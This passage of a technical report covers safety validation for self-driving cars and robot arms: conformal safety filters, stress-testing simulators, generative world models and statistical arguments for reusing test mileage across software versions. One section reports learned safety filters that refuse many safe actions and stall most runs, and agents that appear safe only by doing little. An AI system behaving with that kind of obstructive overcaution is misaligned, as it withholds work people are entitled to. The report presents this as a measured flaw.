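If the model predicts that a car will pass an obstacle with 60 centimetres to spare, and its recent errors have been up to 50 centimetres, the filter plans for a gap of 10 centimetres. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter interferes less. Searching for the worst case raises the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

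Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's models kept making similar predictions, so its disagreement score stayed below the limit until the car crashed. With ACoFi, the safety value appeared to be improving, so the error score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car also crashed. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

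In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal changed the world model's time step or gave it old images, so that its predictions no longer matched the observations. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or an ordinary latent filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. Unfinished runs also became more common with Cao and Bansal's filter, partly because the original policy had never learned to resume a task after an interruption. An unfinished task usually does much less harm than a broken vase, but operators will want to switch off a filter that stops the robot too often.

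They also made 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. These replayed 20 failed and 20 successful sequences of actions under three conditions, with four filters:

- In conditions like those in training, all four filters rescued a substantial number of the failed sequences.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many.
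- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many sequences as the new one.

Replaying the successful sequences tested whether a filter would make them fail, and Cao and Bansal report that theirs preserved task completion. But a replay keeps sending the recorded commands whatever the filter does, so it can't reproduce the stalling that UNISafe showed in simulation. With 20 failed sequences per condition, a single run changes the rescue rate by five percentage points. The advantage with old images is large enough to take seriously, though it comes from one task.

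### What the guarantee allows

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. In a run of T steps, the share of such misses is at most

α + α(traj) + r(T), with probability at least 1 − α(cal)

The target α comes from the update rule, and r(T) accounts for the rule's starting phase. The other two terms come from the cap on the radius. Engineers use calibration runs to choose the cap so that, with probability at least 1 − α(cal), at most a fraction α(traj) of the errors in a new run of the same kind exceed it.

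For the real arm, α was 0.2 and the other two were 0.25. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the limit on the miss rate is 0.45 + 17/T, and it holds with a probability of at least 0.75. For the first 30 steps, or two seconds, the limit is above 100% and so rules out nothing. It allows up to 84 misses in a ten-second run of 150 steps, and it approaches 45% as runs get longer.

The limit also doesn't control when the misses occur, so they could all happen while the tomato is leaving the pan. A miss may not cause a failure if the robot is far from danger. The robot can also be unsafe on a step without a miss, because the value function may be wrong about a state inside the radius.

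A limit on average risk is weak protection against catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between making the average chance of catastrophe per step approach zero and making the total chance approach zero. If the chance of a crash at step t is 1/t, the average over a million steps is about 0.0014%, but the expected number of crashes is about 14.

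The proof also assumes that deployment resembles calibration, which stops being true when the environment changes. If ice pushed every error above the cap, every step could be a miss. Without the cap, adaptive conformal inference would keep the long-run share of misses near its target for any sequence of errors, but sometimes only by making the radius infinite, which would force the robot to use its fallback regardless of the situation. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can also break the assumption if the calibration runs contain no recoveries. They describe the method as reactive and don't claim a formal guarantee of safety, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

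*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) measures the model's errors on calibration data and tightens the safety constraints before the robot operates. This leaves a margin around each planned path, and the real path stays within that margin with a chosen probability. The method protects the robot starting with its first action, whereas a reactive filter has to wait for an error during operation. However, a margin calibrated on dry roads may be much too small for ice.

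An acceptable average can also hide poor handling of one kind of danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested three filters on a simulated ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The first used the latent state of the planner's world model, the second used a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

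| What the filter used | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the cause | Goals reached | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 30% | 15% | 39% | 61% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% | 22% |

All three filters stayed close to the 2% target overall, but the first accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never both refused the dangerous action and accepted the safe one. It could meet the target only by refusing many safe actions, both near walls and elsewhere.

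Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder. These results come from a single maze, but they show that a filter can be both unsafe and obstructive if its representation lacks the relevant object, and making the filter more cautious doesn't fix this.

### Learning new conditions without forgetting the rules

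A filter can help keep a system safe until its model is updated, but the update may itself weaken safe behaviour. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to keep learning, remember earlier conditions and obey a safety rule throughout. None of the agents used a world model, but these aims would also conflict for a policy trained inside one.

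In two of the three simulated benchmarks, running robots lose and regain legs while keeping to a speed limit. In the third, an arm repeatedly closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, with a coffee mug in its way. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

| Learning method for the arm | Tasks completed | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 89% | 112,210 |
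| With a safety constraint on each update (CPO) | 85% | 68,818 |
| With a penalty for tilting and protection of old weights (Safe EWC) | 14% | 25,014 |
| With a safety penalty that adjusts automatically (CPPO-PID) | 1% | 18,057 |

When the task changed from the tap to the button, the CPO agent tipped the mug more often, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It did so again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, and an arm that does little has fewer chances to tip a mug. The safety costs also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages or larger, so the exact ranking is uncertain, though the gap in completed tasks is much clearer.

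The speed-limit benchmarks gave more encouraging results. For one runner, Safe EWC reduced the total cost from about 7,368 with PPO to 393, while the final reward fell by about a fifth. But a robot that runs badly rarely breaks a speed limit, so the rule is easy to keep while learning. Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting old weights less if they were associated with unsafe behaviour. This did little to prevent violations, which suggests that an agent has to retain safe behaviour deliberately, and that letting it forget unsafe behaviour isn't enough.

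The study made the problem easier in two ways. The agents were told when the task changed, so there was no detection delay, and the safety rule was a soft constraint, which limits violations on average but tolerates individual ones. Some violations are acceptable when the risk is a tilted mug in a simulator, but an agent operating near a pedestrian would have to satisfy the rule from the first step after the change, before it had learned anything about the new conditions.

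### Whether a safe fallback exists

Every filter must have a safe alternative for when it rejects an action. Mootz and colleagues define a recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback policy avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere the robot can remain safe indefinitely. If a robot in this set follows the fallback for one step, it is still on the same safe path. Rejecting an action is therefore safe as long as the robot is in the set.

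In their maze, the fallback was to brake. It worked in all 2,500 cases they checked, and once the ball had stopped, nothing could hit it. But another vehicle may hit a stopped car from behind on a freeway, and rising water may reach it on a flooded road. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions. A walking robot can't freeze halfway through a step without falling, and an arm that stops while tilting a pan of hot oil will keep pouring.

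A change in the environment can also make the fallback ineffective. On a dry road, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a lorry 60 metres ahead is inside the recoverable set, because it can stop in 25 metres. On the icy road, it is already outside the set. Even if the filter now brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the lorry at about 46 kilometres per hour. A learned fallback has a further weakness, because it comes from the same world model whose errors made it necessary. Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi determines when to switch to the fallback but doesn't certify that the fallback is safe.

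Retreating to familiar conditions, as UNISafe does, has a similar limit. It works if the unfamiliar conditions are confined to one part of the road or one way of lifting a bag. But worn-out brakes affect a car wherever it drives, so it has no familiar state to return to.

In the two papers on catastrophe, the agent asks a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. In theory, it can then perform nearly as well as the mentor while needing help less and less often. But a car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres while it waits ten seconds for an answer, and in a large outage many cars may ask at once. The car therefore still needs a fallback that gets it to a safe place, where it can wait for a person's help.

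Engineers can test a fallback separately from the filter that triggers it by starting it from many states on dry, wet and icy roads, with new and worn brakes, and recording where it fails. A safety case that relies on stopping needs this evidence for each condition. Where the fallback fails, the car has to slow down earlier or stay off the road, because by the time the filter blocks an action, there may be no safe alternative left.

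## Generating rare events with simulators and world models

Engineers simulate scenes such as a child behind a van on an icy road because a fleet rarely meets them and staging many of them with real cars would be unsafe. Some engineers want to find and fix failures, while others want to estimate how often failures will occur in real traffic. A simulator that produces a thousand crashes may be very useful for finding faults, but it can't be used to estimate the crash rate because nobody knows how often the scenes that led to those crashes would occur on a road.

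### Estimating how often failures occur

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the failures. If each run fails with probability P, then n runs produce about nP failures, with a standard deviation of about √(nP). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(nP), and getting it down to 10% requires about 100 failures. If P is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

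Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than on the road, and then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the car under test fails to stop in time in one in 100 of those. The crash probability is then one in a million per encounter. The tester makes the driver brake hard in half of all runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. 20,000 runs produce about 10,000 hard stops and 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

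This works only if the tester knows which conditions lead to crashes. Suppose the car also crashes once per million encounters in ordinary traffic, perhaps because it misreads a shadow, so that the true rate is two in a million. About 10,000 of the runs have no hard braking, and there is a 99% chance that none of them shows this crash. The tester then reports a rate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but nearly every repetition gives half the true value.

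The weights also depend on p. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the tester assumes, more runs won't correct the estimate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In heavier traffic, the tester has to decide which car should do something dangerous, what it should do and when. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to help with this. Most of the time, the simulated cars drive like those in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The network is rewarded for reducing the variance of the resulting crash rate estimate.

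Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because safety-critical events are so rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning therefore deletes the moments with no risk of an imminent crash and joins the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment where networks were trained only to make the tested car crash, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

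The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at a confidence level of 90%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
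| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car responded to virtual traffic, so a collision damaged nothing.

The evidence is strongest for the 400-metre highway, where the researchers also ran about 234 million ordinary simulations. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the rate of each type of crash. A similar comparison on the track would take 25 million tests, which nobody could run, and a crash that the network had not learned to provoke would probably not appear in 156 tests. Feng and colleagues call their method "unbiased" only in the sense that its expected result matches that of their simulator of ordinary traffic. They varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so the estimated crash rate doesn't include crashes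 in floods or on ice.

### Adaptive stress testing

A tester who only wants to find failures doesn't need weights but still has to avoid absurd failures. Almost any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision.

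A learning program acts as the adversary. At each step it chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement, and receives a reward:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance, where s is the current state, so that unlikely disturbances cost more
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it ends without one, equal to the distance by which the failure was missed

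Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the adversary looks first for any failure and then for the most probable route to one. Suppose a car crashes if a pedestrian suddenly turns back, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or if three sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The three errors together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the search should settle on the pedestrian turning back.

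The adversary doesn't need access to the tested system's internal workings. It can control the simulation by choosing the seeds of its random-number generator, and the same seeds will later reproduce the failure exactly. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary for finding failures that occur in only one of them. Engineers can use this version to search for crashes that an update has introduced. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, and reported that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and did so more efficiently, than the tree search used for aircraft.

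A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor estimate of the total risk. If the most likely route to a crash has a probability of one in a billion, but a million other routes each have a probability of one in ten billion, the total is about one in 10,000. This is the heavy-tail problem again, and fixing the most likely failure would hardly change the total.

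### World models that generate driving scenes

All these methods need a simulator that can produce the dangerous scene. A hand-built simulator can include an elephant only if someone has modelled one, but a learned world model can generate scenes that nobody has built.

Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's driving, rearranging the road and other road users, or describing what they want in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

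Waymo showed simulated scenes with a tornado, a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. These demonstrate the range of events the model can generate, but not how accurately it simulates them. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepminds Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement.

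Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, launched Apollo World on 3 November 2026. In a Chinese column about the launch, *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界*, 魏帅 (2026) describes a virtual city in which cars, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own behaviour. A simulated robotaxi can accept a booking, collect the passenger and complete the trip, with matching camera and lidar data throughout. According to Baidu, the system already helps test Apollo Go and can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, about as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in three years.

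*Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) reports that Baidu's fleet has driven more than 350 million kilometres. At about 100,000 simulated kilometres a day, Apollo World would take nearly ten years to match that distance. If its traffic were as uneventful as real traffic, a danger that occurs once per million kilometres would turn up every ten days. Apollo World's value therefore depends on how well engineers choose the scenes. Simulated distance also doesn't measure physical accuracy or whether skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world, which are both among the criteria Baidu has proposed for world models.

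World Engine starts from real driving. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, describe a cycle with four stages:

1. Find situations in the driving logs that the current system handles badly.
2. Rebuild each one as a three-dimensional scene from the recorded images.
3. Use a learned model of traffic behaviour to generate variations, such as a more aggressive cut-in.
4. Train the driving system on these scenes with reinforcement learning.

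This extra training improved driving on rare dangerous scenes from a public dataset about as much as 14 times more ordinary training data would have. In a production system that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving, it reduced collisions by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. The car then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a human having to take over. By the rule used earlier for clean miles, the road test shows with 95% confidence only that a human has to take over less than once every 67 kilometres, so the evidence for fewer collisions comes entirely from simulation.

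### Traffic that reacts

If a simulator only replays recorded traffic, the other cars can't respond to the car under test. If the test car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive through it. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a project by NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, addresses this with a world model that predicts how the other vehicles will move.

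BirdDreams starts from a single camera image and generates two matching videos, the view from the car and a simple diagram of the scene from above. Other cars' speeds are hard to judge from the driver's view because distant cars seem to move slowly and nearer ones hide them, whereas the diagram has the same scale everywhere. To follow a steering command, BirdDreams shifts and turns the latest diagram as if only the car with the camera were moving. It then predicts what the other cars do, and each video influences the other as they are generated. In one example, the car with the camera cuts into a lane and the car behind slows down.

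The researchers gave the model recorded routes and estimated the car's path from the generated video. On one dataset, the car's position was off by an average of 3.8 metres, slightly more than the width of a US traffic lane (about 3.6 metres). The next-best model was off by 5.9 metres. Some of the error may come from estimating positions from video, and some of it is along the road rather than across it. Still, an error of that size could easily turn a near miss into a crash or the reverse.

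They also showed 25 people pairs of videos in which the tested car did something that the original driver had not done. Each pair compared BirdDreams with a model that lacked the diagram, though both models received a map of the road. In 375 comparisons, viewers found the other vehicles' behaviour more realistic with BirdDreams 57% of the time and with the other model 24% of the time, with the rest tied. Viewers reported impossible motion, such as cars that vanished or passed through objects, in 9% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 27% for the other model. They reported missing reactions in 11% and 19%, respectively.

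These figures understate the faults of both models, because participants could list problems only in the video they liked less. BirdDreams lost 24% of the comparisons, and participants reported a missing reaction in nearly half of those. The test measured whether the traffic looked realistic, which is easier to achieve than matching how often real drivers brake, swerve or fail to notice. With the same start and manoeuvre, BirdDreams produced a collision with one random seed and none with another. Seo and colleagues present this as a way to explore different futures. The share of collisions could be used as a risk estimate only if it were shown to match the share in real traffic.

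### Whether a generator can supply what the corpus lacks

The best argument for these generators is that a model can generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, such as an elephant on a street. In a test of whether the car stops for a large unfamiliar obstacle, small errors in the animal's walk hardly matter. World Engine's results support the narrower claim that real failures become much more useful when engineers replay them with variations. *SAFER* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its developers let partly trained driving policies fail in simulation and trained a world model on the results. Another round of data with more pedestrians raised the system's driving score from 0.77 to 0.80.

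The argument is weaker when the test depends on what happens after something goes wrong, since careful drivers' logs seldom include that. A model trained on these logs tends to reproduce the safe ending whatever the tested car does, according to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). Suppose the logs contain 1,000 cases of a van cutting in close ahead, and the human driver brakes in time in all of them. If the tested car reacts half a second later, the generated van may pull away just soon enough to avoid a crash, so the car passes because of an error in the simulator.

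One remedy is to add the missing outcomes to the training data. *ReSim* (2025) combined real driving with data from a conventional simulator, in which a program chose the steering and speed at random and so did things that expert drivers avoid. This gives the model examples of bad driving and its consequences, but those consequences are only as accurate as the simulator, which may model collisions between cars well and a car floating in a flood poorly.

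A generated scene also doesn't show how often such scenes occur in the real world. If a car hits the elephant in 20 of 1,000 generated encounters, and the scenes are realistic, the estimated chance of a collision is 2% once an elephant is on the road. To get a crash rate, engineers must multiply this by the number of elephants encountered per mile, which the generator can't provide. In importance sampling terms, a written prompt sets q, the distribution that scenes are sampled from, but leaves p, the real-world distribution, unknown. If experts' estimates of how often elephants appear differ by a factor of 100, the resulting crash rates will too, and generating more encounters won't reduce that difference.

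The generator may also misrepresent the same kinds of scene that the tested system mishandles. Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous scene, the car mishandles ten of them, and the generator represents 80 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, testing should expose about eight of the car's ten faults. But if both learned from the same recordings, the 20 kinds that the generator gets wrong may include eight of the ten that the car mishandles. Testing would then expose only two faults, even though the generator's overall accuracy is still 80%.

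Building on Genie 3 should reduce this overlap, because that model was trained mostly on data from outside Waymo's fleet. The benefit is less certain for lidar because internet video has no laser measurements. The model has to use scenes that Waymo's cars have recorded to infer the lidar returns from an elephant or a flooded street.

A realistic scene helps only if engineers choose to test with it and correct the failures it reveals. Waymo showed its generated flood in February 2026, two months before one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The generated scene was a quiet cul-de-sac under standing water, which is a very different test from the fast road with a current across it in San Antonio.

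### Testing the simulator

Before engineers rely on a simulated result, they need evidence that the simulator is right. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that a world model reverses the usual situation. Traditionally, engineers test an unproven driving system in a simulator whose parts they have checked against physics. With a generated world, the simulator is unproven too. They propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the one before:

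- **Level 0:** The generated video looks realistic and remains stable.
- **Level 1:** Different actions lead to correspondingly different results.
- **Level 2:** The developers state the conditions and length of time for which the simulator is valid, and it refuses to give results outside them.
- **Level 3:** Testers can tell a failure of the simulator from a failure of the system under test.
- **Level 4:** Within the stated limits, good results in simulation predict good results in reality.

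They applied parts of the first three levels to two public driving models, Vista and Epona. For 400 clips, they commanded a manoeuvre and used a separate program to estimate what the car in the generated video had done.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Same, with more weight on motion | 52 | 86 |
| Correct manoeuvre (chance is about 13%) | 33% | 54% |
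| Average error in position | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Time before the error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video but was worse at following commands, so realism is a poor guide to whether a model can test a driving system. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, and Vista drifts out of its half-lane before an emergency stop is over. Both models were also poor at starting from rest and stopping. This evidence covers only two models, from 2024 and 2025, and BirdDreams follows routes more accurately than Vista in tests by BirdDreams's developers. But no comparable figures are public for the Waymo World Model.

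Oefinger and colleagues note that reconstructed scenes are easier to check because engineers can compare them with the original recording. But according to Waymo's announcement, a purely reconstructed scene breaks down visually when the tested car strays too far from the recorded route. The scenes that differ most from the recordings add the most to the corpus but are the hardest to verify.

For robot arms, there is some evidence at the highest level. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes WorldGym, which generates video starting from a real image and uses an AI model to judge whether the robot succeeded. According to Oefinger and colleagues, WorldGym's rankings of control policies can correlate with real results. This is useful for common failures such as missed grasps, but it doesn't show that WorldGym can rank policies that injure someone once in a million runs, because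 nobody has real results to compare with its rankings.

Testers also have to check the failures they find. A crash in which the other car appeared out of nowhere is a fault of the generator, and a hundred crashes from one starting scene may all have the same cause. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a way to sort generated failures so that invalid ones and duplicates don't count as additional evidence. Its experiments tested whether the sorting still works as the share of invalid scenes rises, but they don't establish how large that share is for any world model in use.

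### Do real incidents cover the tail?

The most direct way to check a world model is to test it on real incidents kept out of its training data. Engineers give the model the opening seconds of each incident and the recorded driving commands, then compare the generated outcome with the real one. The test set should include near misses as well as crashes, since a model that always predicts a crash would otherwise get a perfect score. The log shows only what happened after the original commands, so engineers who change the commands can check the results against physics or track tests.

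If the model gets 60 out of 60 incidents right, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that it is wrong about fewer than 5% of incidents of the kinds the fleet has already had. This result provides little evidence about kinds that no car has encountered, which were the reason for using a generator.

Engineers can better approximate a test on the rarest events by withholding a whole kind of event from training. For example, they could remove every flood from the training data, generate floods with the trained model, and compare these with the withheld recordings. Repeating this with snow, fallen loads and loose animals would show how well the model predicts kinds of event it has never seen. This would be difficult with a model built on Genie 3, because someone would have to find every flood in a huge video collection and retrain the model without them.

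With less effort, engineers could store a fixed library of generated scenes and, a year later, count how many of the fleet's serious incidents match a scene in the library. They would need to define in advance what counts as a match. If 15 out of 20 incidents match, a quarter were missing from the library, although with so few incidents the true share missing could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. For each match, engineers should also check how the car did in the simulated version. If it passed there but crashed on the road, the simulator was probably wrong about something that affected the outcome.

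## How long safety evidence stays valid

A test result applies to one version of the software in one state of the world. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a claim about a software version's reliability only if the car drove them with that version. But developers update their software often, and roads also change between updates.

A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 200 million miles a year. By the 3/r rule for clean miles, the fleet would need 300 million miles without a serious event, or 18 months of driving, to show that such events happen less than once per 100 million miles. If the developer releases new software every three months, each version would drive only 50 million miles, and even with no serious events, the upper bound would be six per 100 million miles. Supporting the original bound for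 every version would take 24,000 cars. The arithmetic is the same if the software stays fixed and the conditions change every three months.

Waymo's real fleet drove about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, raising its total from just over 220 million to 271.3 million.

Six quarters without a serious event would add up to 300 million miles, but they would support the bound only for the average rate across the six versions. Suppose the sixth version has a true rate of four serious events per 100 million miles. It would cause two on average in its 50 million miles, but there is a 14% chance that it would cause none.

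### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A release that only corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen is no reason to discard 50 million miles of evidence. After a larger change, the old miles should count for less, but it is hard to decide how much less. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to autonomous vehicles.

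Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Assessors rarely have good grounds for a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior they choose. The conservative method requires only a partial belief that the assessor can defend. It covers every prior consistent with that belief and gives the lowest confidence that results from any of them.

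Suppose an assessor wants to show that a car's rate of fatal events is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most ε, a hundredth of p. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above p, where clean miles are least able to rule it out. The odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1, and n clean miles multiply them by about e^((p − ε)n). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the car needs

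n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 476 million miles if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence. Any reduction in the required mileage therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs its own evidence, such as proof that a simple backup system works correctly.

For a new version, the assessor adds φ, their subjective probability that it is no worse than the old one. The table assumes that the old version has driven 69 million clean miles.

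| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles the new version still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its strict target but is less confident about the new one. The assessor should also include any direct grounds for confidence in the new version.

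Once the old version has driven enough clean miles, driving more of them increases the number that the new version needs under this method. A very long clean record makes it likely that the old version is extremely safe, and in the worst case the new version is worse exactly when the old one is extremely safe. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this problem with a stronger assumption, that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true rate. This assumption is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent monitor that can prevent accidents but not cause them.

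Even then, the guaranteed confidence in the new version can't exceed φ before it has driven at all, however long the old version's record. In the example above, if φ is 90%, the new version still needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence. The three researchers also note that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety, so assessors have to justify the premise for each change.

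The same reasoning can apply to seasons. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has completed its winter tests and is about to start driving in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Summer tests could not replace winter tests in this way, because the premise that winter is no more dangerous than summer would be false.

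Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that a single failure rate per mile hides differences between conditions. Suppose an assessor expected 10% of miles to be in heavy rain, but 30% of the logged miles were. The predicted accident rate should then rise even if the car has had no accidents. In a model with a single rate, the predicted rate can only fall as accident-free miles accumulate, so the conservative method may not be conservative when conditions vary. Popov instead proposes estimating the risk in each condition and how often each condition occurs, which requires more detailed records.

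### When a self-updating model is no worse

Whether a self-updating model satisfies the "no worse" premise depends on what it changes and how long it keeps the change. Context inference leaves the weights fixed, so testers can treat it as part of the system, and their results remain relevant while the inferred code stays within the range they tested. AdaJEPA resets after each episode, so testers can evaluate its original weights and update rule together over many episodes, and those results remain relevant as long as later episodes resemble the tested ones.

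A model that keeps its updates, as JEPA-TTT does, may never return to a state that anyone has tested. Suppose it updates every night and each update has an independent 99% chance of leaving the model no worse. The chance that all 90 updates in a quarter do so is only 40%. A later update may repair the damage from an earlier one, so the chance that the final model is worse is not necessarily 60%. But an assessor would need other evidence to claim with 99% confidence that it is no worse than the original. Updates can make a model worse in some respects, as in Williams and colleagues' model car, where they improved some predictions but worsened others.

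Developers can raise φ by testing each update before the robot uses it, but they have to test the whole robot. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a simulated car's controller and saved it at five stages of training. They ran each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without a separate monitor that could apply the brakes. The table compares two stages in heavy vehicle traffic.

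| | Earlier controller | Later controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With more training, the controller alone crashed 26% less often, but the controller and monitor together crashed 18% more often. The controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones that the monitor couldn't prevent. The experiment shows that a better controller or world model can make a robot less safe when engineers leave the monitor unchanged. It doesn't show how common this problem is, because the simulated car was far more dangerous than any real robotaxi.

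### Waymo's crash record

The largest published record for driverless cars is Waymo's, which covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and mileage. Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals on its charts. The intervals here are approximate and are calculated from the counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

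| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

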